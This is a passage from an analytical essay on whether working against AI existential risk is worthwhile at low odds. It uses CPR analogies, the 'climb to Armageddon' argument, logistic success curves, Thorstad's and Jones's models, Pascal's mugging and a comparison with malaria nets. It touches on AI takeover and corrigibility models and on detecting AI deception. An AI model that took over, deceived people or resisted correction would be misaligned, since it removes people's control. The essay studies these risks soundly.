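A man whose heart has stopped will die unless something changes, so a bystander who tries CPR can hardly lower his chance of survival. The realistic fear is that he'll survive with severe brain damage. In CARES's counts, about 2.1% of patients who got bystander CPR left hospital alive but severely impaired, against 1.8% of those who didn't. As a rough estimate from those raw figures, 400 attempts produce about one extra survivor with severe brain damage and about 20 extra survivors without it.

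Unlike a patient in cardiac arrest, humanity is alive, and Coxon himself thought that existing AI posed no risk of extinction, so it still has a lot to lose. Even if the chance of survival is only 10%, a mistaken effort could cut it to 5%.

"AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) argues that safety work could do harm in just this way. In its example, a rock climber who is certain to fall is four feet up and asks you for chalk to improve her grip. You should refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, which might then kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

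Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen at some point. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for 10,000 or more deaths.)
2. A first failure by a more powerful AI can be expected to do more damage.
3. Safety work raises the level of power you should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

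It follows that people should not do AI safety work. Cappelen and colleagues treat this as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to pick a premise to reject. They don't object to safety in general. The second and third premises don't hold for surgery, for example, because sterilising a scalpel doesn't lead to a more dangerous one.

Suppose that without safety work AI fails early and kills 100,000 people, and that with safety work it fails late and kills ten million. If failure is certain, the work leads to 9.9 million more deaths. If the work instead has a 30% chance of preventing failure altogether, the expected toll is still seven million. With these invented numbers, the work would have to prevent failure more than 99% of the time to reduce expected deaths.

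Cappelen and colleagues use "optimism" for the view that safety can improve that much, and they give three reasons to doubt it. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, such as programmers, regulators and off-switches, which limits its reliability. Safety also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, like hitting a shrinking bullseye, while causing damage takes no precision. And if AI helps with safety, its power to protect and its power to harm may stay roughly equal on average, but one bad fluctuation would be enough for disaster, and a later one would be worse.

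In a footnote they consider the optimistic view most relevant here, that safety work makes sense even if it will almost certainly fail, as long as there is some chance of avoiding catastrophe. They aren't convinced, because they expect the harm from failure to outgrow the benefit of success.

That answer works only while the damage can still grow. Cappelen and colleagues concede in another footnote that once the climber is high enough for any fall to kill her, climbing higher makes no difference. They reply that AI may have no such limit, since it could do worse than kill everyone. But many of the most pessimistic forecasters expect a superintelligence's first serious failure to kill everyone. If those forecasters are right, and if nothing worse than death is at stake, safety work can't make that failure worse, and even a 1% chance of preventing it would be a gain. The argument is stronger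 against people who expect a series of growing disasters.

Even there, the argument holds only if the early disaster changes what happens next, as when the climber breaks her ankle and goes home. If AI companies instead repair the fault and carry on, the late disaster follows the early one. In the example above, 10.1 million people then die without safety work, against an expected seven million with it, so the work is worth doing after all.

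Cappelen and colleagues discuss a reply of this kind, in which a terrorist will blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first disaster will be the larger one in the town, but of course you should still save it. They agree that this case is complicated. They answer that nobody can be sure the later disasters will come, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. They also suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more money, which would bring the final disaster sooner.

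Those are reasonable possibilities, but they fit poorly with the paper's discussion of learning. Cappelen and colleagues also consider the reply that a serious first failure might teach people more than a mild one. They answer that looking at many climbs instead of one changes nothing, because the same reasoning applies to each climb separately. But the climbs aren't separate if one disaster can prompt people to prevent the next. We then need to know how companies and governments would react to a disaster that killed 100,000 people. Perhaps they would stop, but we can't learn that from an argument about a climber.

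Some measures, such as a net, reduce the damage from a fall instead of preventing it. Cappelen and colleagues think such measures face the same obstacles as prevention and may also delay the failure. But they accept that it might be worth fixing handles to the rock, which the climber could use to get higher and could also grab as she fell.

Some work on AI risk, such as a treaty that stopped companies from building more powerful systems, would be more like talking the climber down than handing out chalk. Cappelen and colleagues say their conclusion might support bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware. So the argument gives Ines no reason to stay in insurance, though it might give her a reason to be choosy about jobs. Marta's tests help to keep the climber low if companies hold back a model when her institute finds a dangerous ability in it, but she may be handing out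 chalk if they mainly use the results to reassure investors.

### When medicine stops

Rescuers don't continue CPR forever. In 2025, crews or doctors pronounced 43.4% of the patients in CARES, the American registry, dead at the scene and another 10.2% in the emergency department. Medicine has developed several ways to decide when to stop, and anyone who uses CPR to argue for persistence should consider those too.

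Doctors call a treatment futile when they judge it too unlikely to help to be worth giving. In 1990 Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen proposed a number for this in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. If a treatment has been useless in the last 100 cases, whether in a doctor's own experience, in that of colleagues or in published data, doctors should regard it as futile. This is quantitative futility. (They also described a qualitative kind, in which a treatment does something but the patient gets no benefit, for example because it only preserves permanent unconsciousness.)

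A hundred failures in a row don't prove that the chance of success is zero. If a treatment worked 3% of the time, the chance of 100 straight failures would be only about 5%, so a doctor who sees this can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 3%. But if the treatment worked 1% of the time, the chance would be 37%. In Sweden, 0.9% of patients survived when CPR began more than 14 minutes after they collapsed. A doctor who saw 100 of those patients would have about a 40% chance of seeing no survivors, and might call the treatment futile even though about one patient in 110 survives.

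Whether a one in 110 chance is worth trying for depends on what the attempt involves. It might justify a few minutes of compressions but not a month in intensive care. So the threshold of 100 combines a fact about the treatment with a judgement about what it is worth, just as Ines's "worthwhile amount" does. The rule also counts every survivor as a success, even one who would have lived without CPR. If some of those late survivors would have, even one in 110 overstates the benefit.

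Ambulance crews use termination-of-resuscitation rules, which rely on signs they can check on the spot. A common rule for crews with basic equipment lets them stop if no emergency responder saw the collapse, no one has delivered a shock, and the heart hasn't restarted. According to *Validation of the Termination of Resuscitation Rules in Detroit*, Michigan crews need a doctor's permission to stop, and Detroit crews who can't restart the heart continue CPR for 30 minutes before they consult one, though they can call earlier.

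A do-not-resuscitate order tells staff not to attempt CPR. Often the patient, or a relative on the patient's behalf, agrees to it well before any emergency. They may do so partly because the odds are poor, and partly because of the kind of life that would follow. Among nursing-home residents in the 2025 registry, 4.5% survived and only 1.9% survived without severe brain damage. A resident can understand from these figures that CPR might save her and still refuse it.

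Nobody has the authority to sign a do-not-resuscitate order for humanity. Ines can choose not to spend her life on the problem, but that decision covers only her own work, and the other 8.3 billion people may still want to be saved.

The rule of 100 fails for the simpler reason that there have been no attempts to survive superintelligence. Having no attempts to count is compatible with any chance of success from 0% to 100%, so it neither shows that the effort is futile nor gives any reassurance. People can look for similar cases, such as earlier attempts to control dangerous technologies, but then they have to argue about how similar those cases are, which an ambulance crew doesn't have to do for each new patient.

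A stopping rule can also look right just because people follow it. If crews always stop when a certain sign appears, every patient with that sign dies, and the records seem to confirm that the sign means death. Researchers can check by finding patients with the same sign whom crews kept treating. The Detroit study helps with this because it covers the periods before and after the city adopted its rule. Nobody could check a rule for humanity that way. If everyone stopped work on AI risk once p(doom) reached some figure, and disaster followed, there would be no comparison case in which people had kept working.

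Ambulance crews don't need statistics to know that CPR is futile on a body that is already stiff, because the stiffness shows that the person can't be revived. For humanity, the equivalent would be an AI system that had already taken control and that nobody could remove. People in that position could work out from causes that further effort was useless, much as Dummett allowed. Nobody has good evidence that humanity is in that position now, and a p(doom) of 90% or even 99% is a forecast that it very likely will be.

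Until then, the best guide may be O'Keefe's advice to bystanders. He tells them "don't dwell on how long they've been down", although his own study found no benefit from CPR that began after ten minutes. The advice is good because a bystander usually can't know exactly how long it has been, and losing a life by wrongly walking away is far worse than spending a few minutes trying in vain. The stakes are about as lopsided for someone deciding whether to sign a petition or write to a politician about AI. They are less lopsided for Ines, so she does need to consider her chances of success.

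Stopping rules could still be useful for particular methods. Researchers can try a technique for detecting deception in AI systems on hundreds of existing models, and if it fails on the first hundred, they have a reason to drop it, much as a doctor would. Success is a less reliable guide, because a technique that works on every model today might fail on a system far more capable than its testers, and nobody has data on such a system.

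## What a unit of effort buys at different odds

In the Swedish study, early CPR multiplied the odds of survival by about 2.15, which raised a patient's chance from 4% to about 8%. The same multiplication would raise a 50% chance to 68%, a gain of 18 percentage points instead of four. Yudkowsky thinks effort against AI risk works the same way. If he is right, the same work raises the chance of survival much less when survival is unlikely.

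### Odds, bits and the S-shaped curve

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, or *p*/(1 − *p*). A 50% chance means odds of 1, and a 1% chance means odds of 1/99. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2 they are measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the odds. A 50% chance is zero bits, 1% is about −6.6 and 0.1% is about −10.

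One bit doubles the odds. At a 1% chance, the odds go from 1/99 to 2/99, which is two chances in 101, or 1.98%. The last column of this table shows the gain multiplied by 8 billion people, assuming that doom kills everyone.

| Chance of survival | After one more bit | Gain in points | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 8 million |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 | 78 million |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 | 655 million |
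| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.33 billion |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 379 million |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 | 40 million |

At a 1% chance of survival, one bit adds about one-seventeenth as much as it does at 50%, but that is still 78 million expected lives, a little less than the population of Germany. It is also twice what one bit adds at 99%, so a person whose p(doom) is 99% has more to gain from one bit than a person whose p(doom) is 1%.

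Plotting the chance of survival against log-odds gives an S-shaped line, the logistic success curve. If *L* is the natural logarithm of the odds, then

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*L*)), and the slope of the curve is *p*(1 − *p*).

The slope is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0099 at 1%, a ratio of about 25. The ratio for a whole bit is only 17 because the slope changes over a step that long, increasing on the way up from 1% and decreasing on the way up from 50%.

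Yudkowsky used the curve in 2017 in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional conversation about computer security. Amber has invested in a company that builds trading drones, and its boss doesn't take security seriously. She asks Coral, an expert, to help anyway, since raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be so valuable. Coral replies that effort doesn't add percentage points like that. If she were very tactful she might improve the odds fivefold, from 1,000,000 to one against to 200,000 to one against, which is 0.0% before and 0.0% after. A project that started at 15% would be worth her time, she says. (The same fivefold improvement would take it to 47%.)

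Coral advises Amber to give up on this company, and she is probably right, because Amber could look for a better-run one. Humanity has no such alternative, but people who work on AI risk can choose among several projects, and Coral's reasoning applies to that choice. In 2022 Yudkowsky used the same curve to argue for carrying on, counting each bit as a "dignity point".

When the starting chance is low, each bit adds more if others contribute bits too. Seven bits raise a 1% chance to 56%, and ten raise 0.1% to just over 50%. Starting from 1%, the first bit adds one point and the seventh adds 17. But the order is arbitrary. If seven teams each supply one bit, losing any one team lowers the chance from 56% to 39%. So Marta needs to know whether her 10% chance of survival already includes the work she expects from everyone else. If it does, her bit adds the eight points shown in the table. If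 it leaves out work that others will do, her bit could add up to 17.

### If effort adds up in some other way

Nobody has measured whether work on AI risk multiplies the odds, so the logistic curve is an assumption. One way to justify it is to suppose that people survive if total progress on safety passes some unknown threshold, and that their beliefs about the threshold follow a logistic distribution, a bell shape with fairly fat tails. Each unit of progress then adds the same number of bits. If their beliefs followed a normal distribution instead, a small step at 1% would raise the chance of survival about 1/15 as much as the same step at 50%, rather than 1/25 as much. The choice between these distributions matters less than whether survival depends on one thing or on several.

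Suppose that five independent things must all go right, and that each has a 50% chance. The chance of survival is then 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. One more bit on any one of the five raises it to 4.2%, a gain of only about one point, because the other four will probably not all work. One more bit on all five raises it to 13.2%, a gain of ten points, or about twice the sum of the five separate gains. When every requirement must be met, the least likely one deserves the most attention, because raising a requirement from 10% to 20% doubles the overall chance, while raising one from 80% to 90% increases it by only an eighth.

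*Universal Doomsday* (2013) applies this multiplication to civilisations that face several independent threats. It treats every survival rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for each threat, so the average is 1/2. Before considering other evidence, the chance of surviving *N* threats is therefore (1/2)^*N*, which is about 6% for four threats and one in a thousand for ten. These low figures depend on assuming complete ignorance about each threat, but people usually know something about the threats they face.

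The calculation changes a lot if any one of several things would be enough for humanity to survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, sort the ways humanity could survive into four. Scientific obstacles or a ban might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. If AI becomes that powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would.

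If each of the four routes had an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 34%. Raising one route to 20% would bring the total to 42%. The total rises by nearly three-quarters of that 10-point improvement because the other three routes would all fail 73% of the time. So if there are many separate ways to survive, poor odds make work on each of them more valuable. However, the routes are unlikely to be fully independent. Fierce competition between companies, for example, could both prevent a ban and leave too little time to test for dangerous systems, in which case adding a route would help less than this calculation suggests.

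Real accounts of the risk often mix the two structures. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, build doom from four probabilities: *p₁*, that transformative AI arrives; *p₂*, that it then takes over; *p₃*, that it is badly aligned; and *p₄*, that even a well-aligned one is not corrigible, meaning that people can't correct it. (Here *p₁* doesn't mean the risk with effort, as it did earlier.) Their formula is

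p(doom) = *p₁p₂p₃* + *p₁p₂*(1 − *p₃*)*p₄*.

Preventing either the arrival of advanced AI or its takeover is enough to avoid doom. After a takeover, humanity needs the AI to be both aligned and corrigible. With invented chances of 90% for arrival, 80% for a takeover after arrival, 50% for bad alignment and 50% for a lack of corrigibility, p(doom) is 54%. Halving the chance of a takeover lowers p(doom) to 27%, but halving the chance of bad alignment lowers it only to 45%, because a well-aligned system might still not be corrigible.

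### When the odds themselves are uncertain

Few people should be sure where on the curve humanity stands. Suppose a researcher is 90% confident that humanity's chance of survival is 0.1%, and 10% confident that it is 30%. Her overall estimate is 3.09%. She has a project that would add one bit in either case.

| View | Her credence | Chance of survival | After one bit | Gain × credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
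| Grim | 90% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.09 points |
| Hopeful | 10% | 30% | 46.2% | 1.62 points |

The project adds 1.7 points on average, and about 95% of that comes from the 10% chance that the hopeful view is right. Someone certain of the grim view would expect a gain of only 0.1 points, one-seventeenth as much. So even for someone who thinks a very grim forecast is probably right, the small chance that it is wrong can account for nearly all the value of acting.

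The doubt can't be arbitrarily small, because the hopeful view accounts for 62% of the gain at 1% credence but only 14% at 0.1%. A person who has looked hard at the reasons for hope and rejected them may honestly end up with a credence that low.

She also can't work out the gain from her average. Adding one bit to 3.09% would raise it to 6.0%, a gain of 2.9 points, but she should expect a gain of only 1.7. People who report a single p(doom) hide this difference, because two people who both say 97% may stand to gain very different amounts from the same work.

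### Counting bits or counting survival

Log-odds are a convenient unit for people who disagree about humanity's chances, though maximizing them may be a poor goal. If Marta puts survival at 10% and a colleague puts it at 50%, they can still agree that a new test for dangerous abilities would add a tenth of a bit to the log-odds of survival, then argue separately about how much that gain matters.

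When each option leads to a known chance of survival, maximizing log-odds and maximizing the chance of survival rank the options identically, since higher odds always mean a higher chance. The two goals differ in how much they justify sacrificing for an improvement. Someone maximizing log-odds would sacrifice as much to raise the chance from 0.001% to 0.002% as from 50% to 67%, while someone maximizing the chance of survival would sacrifice about 17,000 times less for the smaller improvement. Ines would agree with the second person, as would anyone else with something valuable to give up.

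Maximising the chance of survival and maximising average log-odds can also lead to different choices between gambles. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 1% chance of survival, while a coin toss decides whether a second plan gives a 10% chance or a 0.01% chance. The second plan gives a 5% chance overall, so someone who wants people to survive should choose it. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only 0.33%, so someone maximising average log-odds would choose the first plan and give up four-fifths of the chance of survival.

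The same person might refuse to learn more about the odds. Suppose the best estimate of the chance of survival is 5%, and a study will show that it is either 0.1% or 9.9%, with equal probability. The average chance is still 5%, but the average log-odds fall to the equivalent of about 1%. Below 50%, any such news lowers average log-odds, even though the study harms nobody and might help people choose better projects.

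Consider two projects when the grim view has a 90% chance of being right and the hopeful view has a 10% chance. The first would add three bits if the grim view is right and nothing otherwise. The second would add one bit if the hopeful view is right and nothing otherwise. The first project adds more expected bits (2.7 versus 0.1), but the second raises the expected chance of survival more (1.6 percentage points versus 0.6).

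As a rule of thumb, trying to gain bits makes sense when a person expects many later chances to gain more, with no single chance bringing a large win. Early bits then matter because of where later ones will lead, just as a young saver cares more about percentage growth than about this year's interest. The rule fails when someone treats bits as the final goal.

### Thorstad's argument that pessimism lowers the stakes

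All these calculations assign survival a fixed value. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that value should depend on how dangerous the world is. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he tries to refute the claim that reducing the risk of human extinction has astronomical value, and argues that high estimates of the risk make that claim harder to defend.

His starting point is a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord, another philosopher. Each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*. Each century also carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is

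*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of getting through the century rises by *fr*. If humanity does get through, it has this century's *v* plus a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which add up to *v*/*r*. So the action is worth

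*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

A 1% relative cut in the risk is worth 0.01*v* whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%, because two effects cancel out. When the risk is higher, the same relative cut raises the chance of survival by more, but the future it saves will probably end soon anyway.

Comparing equal cuts in percentage points makes things worse for a pessimist, though she might favor it because a 20% risk is easier to reduce by one point than a 2% risk. Cutting the risk by a fixed number of points is worth that number times *v*/*r*, which is a hundred times less at a risk of 20% than at 0.2%. Combining the model with log-odds gives a similar result. If the chance of surviving each century is *s*, one extra bit this century is worth *vs*/(1 + *s*), or about 0.01*v* when *s* is 1% and 0.33*v* when it is 50%. The pessimist's bit is then worth 34 times less than the bit of someone at even odds,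 rather than 17 times less.

*High risk, low reward* also tests more generous assumptions. If later centuries grow steadily more valuable, so that the tenth is worth ten times the present one, a 10% cut in this century's 20% risk is worth half a century of present human life. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. If every century is equally valuable, cutting the risk by 10% in all of them is worth only five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by 90% is worth 45 centuries.

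Some critics think that Thorstad's risks are too high. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's suggestion that a common assumption of 0.1% a year, roughly 10% a century, is at least ten times too high. If so, removing a fixed number of percentage points of risk is worth about ten times as much. But only optimists can use this reply, because someone who puts the risk at 20% or 90% doesn't accept its premise.

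Ines can take less comfort from this than it seems. In the simple model, cutting this century's risk by 1% is worth one hundredth of a century of life for the whole world, or one year. Thorstad grants that reducing the risk "may yet be valuable". His argument is a reason to compare reducing the risk with other good causes, such as relieving poverty, instead of assuming that it beats them all.

### A short dangerous period

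The pessimist's best answer is that the risk won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought a civilisation passes through a "time of perils" between gaining the power to destroy itself and learning to control that power. If it survives that period, it may last a very long time.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after it. The later centuries are then worth 999*v*, so surviving this century is worth *v* + 999*v* = 1,000*v*. Cutting this century's risk by 1%, from 20% to 19.8%, adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of surviving it. The action is therefore worth 0.002 × 1,000*v* = 2*v*, or two centuries of human life, instead of 0.01*v*, or one year.

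The level of risk no longer cancels out, because what comes after this century is assumed not to depend on it. The same fractional cut is therefore worth more when the risk now is higher. The apparent value of the bits in the earlier tables also depends on this assumption.

The reply needs two things to be true: the danger must end soon, and the later risk must be very low. With a present risk of 20% per century, Thorstad's formula gives these values for a 1% cut in this century's risk:

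| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20*v* | 0.16*v* | 0.04*v* | 0.01*v* |
| 0.1% | 2.0*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.28*v* | 0.01*v* |
| 0.01% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 2.7*v* | 0.01*v* |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the gain from reducing it now almost disappears. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The first faces this risk for a weekend and will have a long, happy life if she survives, so she should spend a lot on safety. The second faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever she does today, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

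Thorstad doubts that the period of danger will be short. Pessimists blame new technology for the present risk, and technology will keep advancing, so they need a reason to expect the risk to fall. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds no account of how wisdom would reduce the risk as much as the argument requires. He also considers the possibility that nations unite under one government. China and India each already have more than 15% of the world's people, so a world government would act for at most about seven times as many people as either country's government does. That would give it more reason to reduce the risk, but not thousands of times more.

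Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a rich society should move its money from consumption to safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that in Aschenbrenner's model the risk comes from consumption, while pessimists mostly fear technology, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. The result also assumes that societies spend as they should, but each country would prefer to leave the expense to the others.

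Thorstad sets aside in a footnote the argument that matters most for AI. A superintelligence that people could trust might end the time of perils itself, by managing the other risks. He says the question is too large for one paper. It seems plausible that a system capable of killing everyone would, with different goals, be capable of stopping most other disasters, but nobody can put a trustworthy number on the risk that would remain. The argument also favours some kinds of work over others. A reliable method of alignment might end the danger within decades, while a ban that held without one would keep humanity in the dangerous period, with the risk that somebody breaks it in any later century. (The ban could still be the better choice, if it cut the risk by much more or gave people time to find the method.)

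A critic quoted in Thorstad's blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* replies that nobody has to prove the time of perils, because even a small credence in it would raise the expected stakes. With 10% credence in the version where a 1% cut is worth 2*v*, and the rest in constant risk, the cut is worth 0.21*v*, about 20 times what constant risk alone would give. With 1% credence, it is worth 0.03*v*. This is the same kind of calculation as the hopeful tenth, and it is reasonable at those credences. Extending it to credences of one in a trillion and futures of unlimited size leads to Pascal's mugging, where a minute chance of a vast reward outweighs everything else.

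### What spending is worth to people alive today

People who don't care about the far future can ignore this dispute and still want to avoid being killed. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that governments should reason in roughly this way. They say that arguments from the far future would justify extreme sacrifices that democratic voters won't accept, while ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

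In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the roughly $10 million that US government agencies use as the value of an average American life. By that standard, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). He also points to Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of around 0.3% and led the United States to give up nearly 4% of GDP.

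His model has one representative person, who divides income between consumption and reducing a single risk that arrives at the end of a fixed period. Jones assumes that

- without any spending, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years;
- spending can remove at most half of that risk;
- spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- the lives of future generations count for nothing.

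Jones calculates that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level falls to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable, and rises to 29.5% if future people together count as much as everyone alive today. Jones then ran ten million simulations, varying the risk between 0% and 2% along with the other main assumptions. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the runs it was best to spend at least 1%, and in 33% it was best to spend nothing.

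These percentages look too high. By Jones's figures, removing the entire 1% risk is worth $100,000 a person, or about 12% of GDP a year for ten years. Yet in his baseline, people pay 15.8% a year to remove a third of it. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft, whose equation measures a life in years of income but counts ten years of spending as one. Without that mismatch, the baseline assumptions wouldn't justify any spending, because spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 a person and remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk, worth about $25,000.

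A 1% risk is far below the estimates that alarm people, so that result doesn't justify doing nothing. If the risk is 10%, Hubinger's lower bound, and the other assumptions stay the same, spending a year's GDP reduces it by 2.5 percentage points. That reduction is worth $250,000 a person before any discount for the ten-year wait, or about three times the cost. A cheaper way to reduce the risk would be worth funding at lower odds too. Jones doesn't claim to know how effective the spending would be, and he told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

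In Jones's model, spending nothing is best when the risk is very low or the money does very little. But his assumption that the first dollar removes the most risk, and each later dollar less, can mislead pessimists. The logistic curve behaves roughly that way near the top, where each bit halves the remaining risk, but near the bottom the first bit adds the least to the chance of survival. Suppose that one bit costs a year of the world's income, and that a life, after Jones's adjustment for the ten-year wait, is worth about 120 years of income. At a 50% chance of survival, one bit is worth 20 years of income to the people now alive. At 1% it is worth about 1.2 years, slightly more than it costs. At 0.1% it is worth six weeks, and people who valued only their own lives would need something cheaper to try.

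## When one person's share of the effect is tiny

In Jones's model, one representative person sets spending for a whole country, but Ines controls only her own time. She could agree that the world should spend far more on AI risk and still think that five years of her life would make no difference.

Suppose Ines thinks that doom is 90% likely without a serious effort to prevent it, and that such an effort would cut the risk by two percentage points. If 10,000 people, including Ines, each give five years to it and contribute equally, her work has a 0.0002% chance, or one in 500,000, of averting disaster. People often answer a doubt about the 0.0002% by pointing to the 90% chance of disaster if nobody tries.

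An equal share is only a rough guide. If the institute would otherwise have hired someone almost as good, Ines adds only the difference between the two of them. If that difference is a tenth of a share, her chance is one in five million. Her chance could also be larger than an equal share if the chance of success follows the logistic curve as effort increases. On that curve, removing any one contribution to a long shot can lower the chance of success by more than the average per contribution.

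### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers have a stock example of someone who takes a tiny chance too seriously. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents it as a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for the wallet anyway and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses. The mugger then claims to have magical powers from the "Seventh Dimension", and Pascal admits to a one in 10 quadrillion chance that he has them and will keep his word. The ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. On average, Pascal would gain 100 happy days by giving up one. He can find no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

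Baumann (2009) notes in *Counting on numbers* that Pascal had used a better defence earlier in the conversation. When the mugger raised his offer from 100 livres to 20,000, Pascal believed him less. If belief falls at least as fast as the promise grows, a bigger promise never improves the deal. This defence is less useful against arguments about AI risk, because the stakes include the 8 billion people now alive, and nobody can raise that number to win an argument. People who count future generations can still argue for much larger stakes.

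Critics sometimes call work on AI safety a Pascal's mugging. *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* gives the common reply that disaster is quite plausible, so nobody is relying on a tiny probability. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) thinks both sides are wrong. He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. You think there is a "1 in a bajillion" chance that he can do it. The stranger replies that this can't be a mugging, because the chance of hell is 50%. But you would still keep your wallet, because the 50% has nothing to do with whether paying him would help.

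One reader replied that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually discussing what governments should do. That is a fair defence, because a government could much more plausibly reduce a large risk than Ines could.

Thornley thinks an individual's chance is high enough, since any reader of the post is "at most like 4 degrees of separation" from presidents and the heads of AI companies. But this shows only that a route exists, and the chance of success along it could be almost anything. If each of four people has a one-in-ten chance of passing the influence on, it reaches the president one time in 10,000. If each has a one-in-100 chance, it does so one time in 100 million. In either case, the president might still ignore it.

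### The same career spent on malaria nets

Money or time spent on one long shot can't be spent on anything else. Cohen, in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, suggests telling a mugger who claims to be an alien that you are saving your resources for an alien who has some evidence. Ines already has an alternative, because she could keep her insurance job and give part of her salary to charity.

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) assumes that $10,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, saves 2.5 lives. At that rate, someone who gives $10,000 a year for 40 years saves 100 people. The table compares this with 40 years of work on AI risk, assuming that disaster would kill 8 billion people.

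| Personal chance of averting disaster | Expected deaths averted | Compared with the nets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 8 | about one-twelfth as many |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 80 times as many |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 8,000 times as many |

The two careers do equally well at a chance of one in 80 million. Over five years, the nets would save 12 or 13 people, so the break-even chance is one in 640 million. Ines's equal share of one in 500,000 and the reduced figure of one in five million are both far above that. If she accepts those estimates and wants to avert as many deaths as she can on average, she should have taken the job.

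Ines could reasonably distrust the estimates. The AI figures have to account for the chance of causing doom as well as the chance of averting it, as Thornley accepts. If she has three chances in a million of averting disaster and two in a million of causing it, the net figure is one in a million, and a small error in either could make it negative. The malaria figure is firmer because charities can count bed nets and deaths. But a pessimist should discount it, because if AI kills everyone in ten years, the children saved by the nets will die then too.

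Kosonen's figures for AI are deliberately cautious. Following other philosophers, she puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% over the next century and supposes that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of it. If the effect is proportional, $10,000 buys a one in 10 billion chance of averting disaster. Counting only people now alive, that saves 0.8 of a life in expectation, which is less than the nets would save. If the risk is 10% and the money still removes a hundredth of it, $10,000 saves 80 lives in expectation. So a high p(doom) does matter when people have reason to think that their work removes a fixed fraction of the risk.

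Counting future people also changes the comparison. On the cautious figures, Kosonen calculates that AI safety beats the nets if at least 25 billion people can be expected to live more than a century from now. With a steady population of 11 billion, humanity would meet that threshold with an expected future of only 265 years.

### Whether a large enough prize always wins

If the stakes can grow without limit, a long shot with any probability above zero has the higher expected value once its payoff is large enough. Fanaticism is the philosophical term for the view that a tiny probability of a large enough good is better than any certain modest good. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues for this view using a deliberately uncomfortable case. You can spend $2,000 on bed nets and save one life for certain, or spend it on research that has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely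 many blissful lives in the distant future. A fanatic would fund the research even if its chance of success were one in 10¹⁰⁰ and the nets would save a billion people.

Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is wrong but argues that the alternatives are worse. Almost anyone would give up saving one life for certain in exchange for a 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion. It seems reasonable to keep making similar exchanges, each time accepting a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more people. After about 14 million exchanges, the chance is one in a million, and further exchanges can make it as small as you like. If every exchange was an improvement, the last gamble is better than the certain rescue.

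To avoid fanaticism, you have to refuse one of the exchanges or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, shows that every theory faces a version of this choice. A theory must be reckless about tiny chances, be so timid that it permits giving up a gain of any size to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or allow that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

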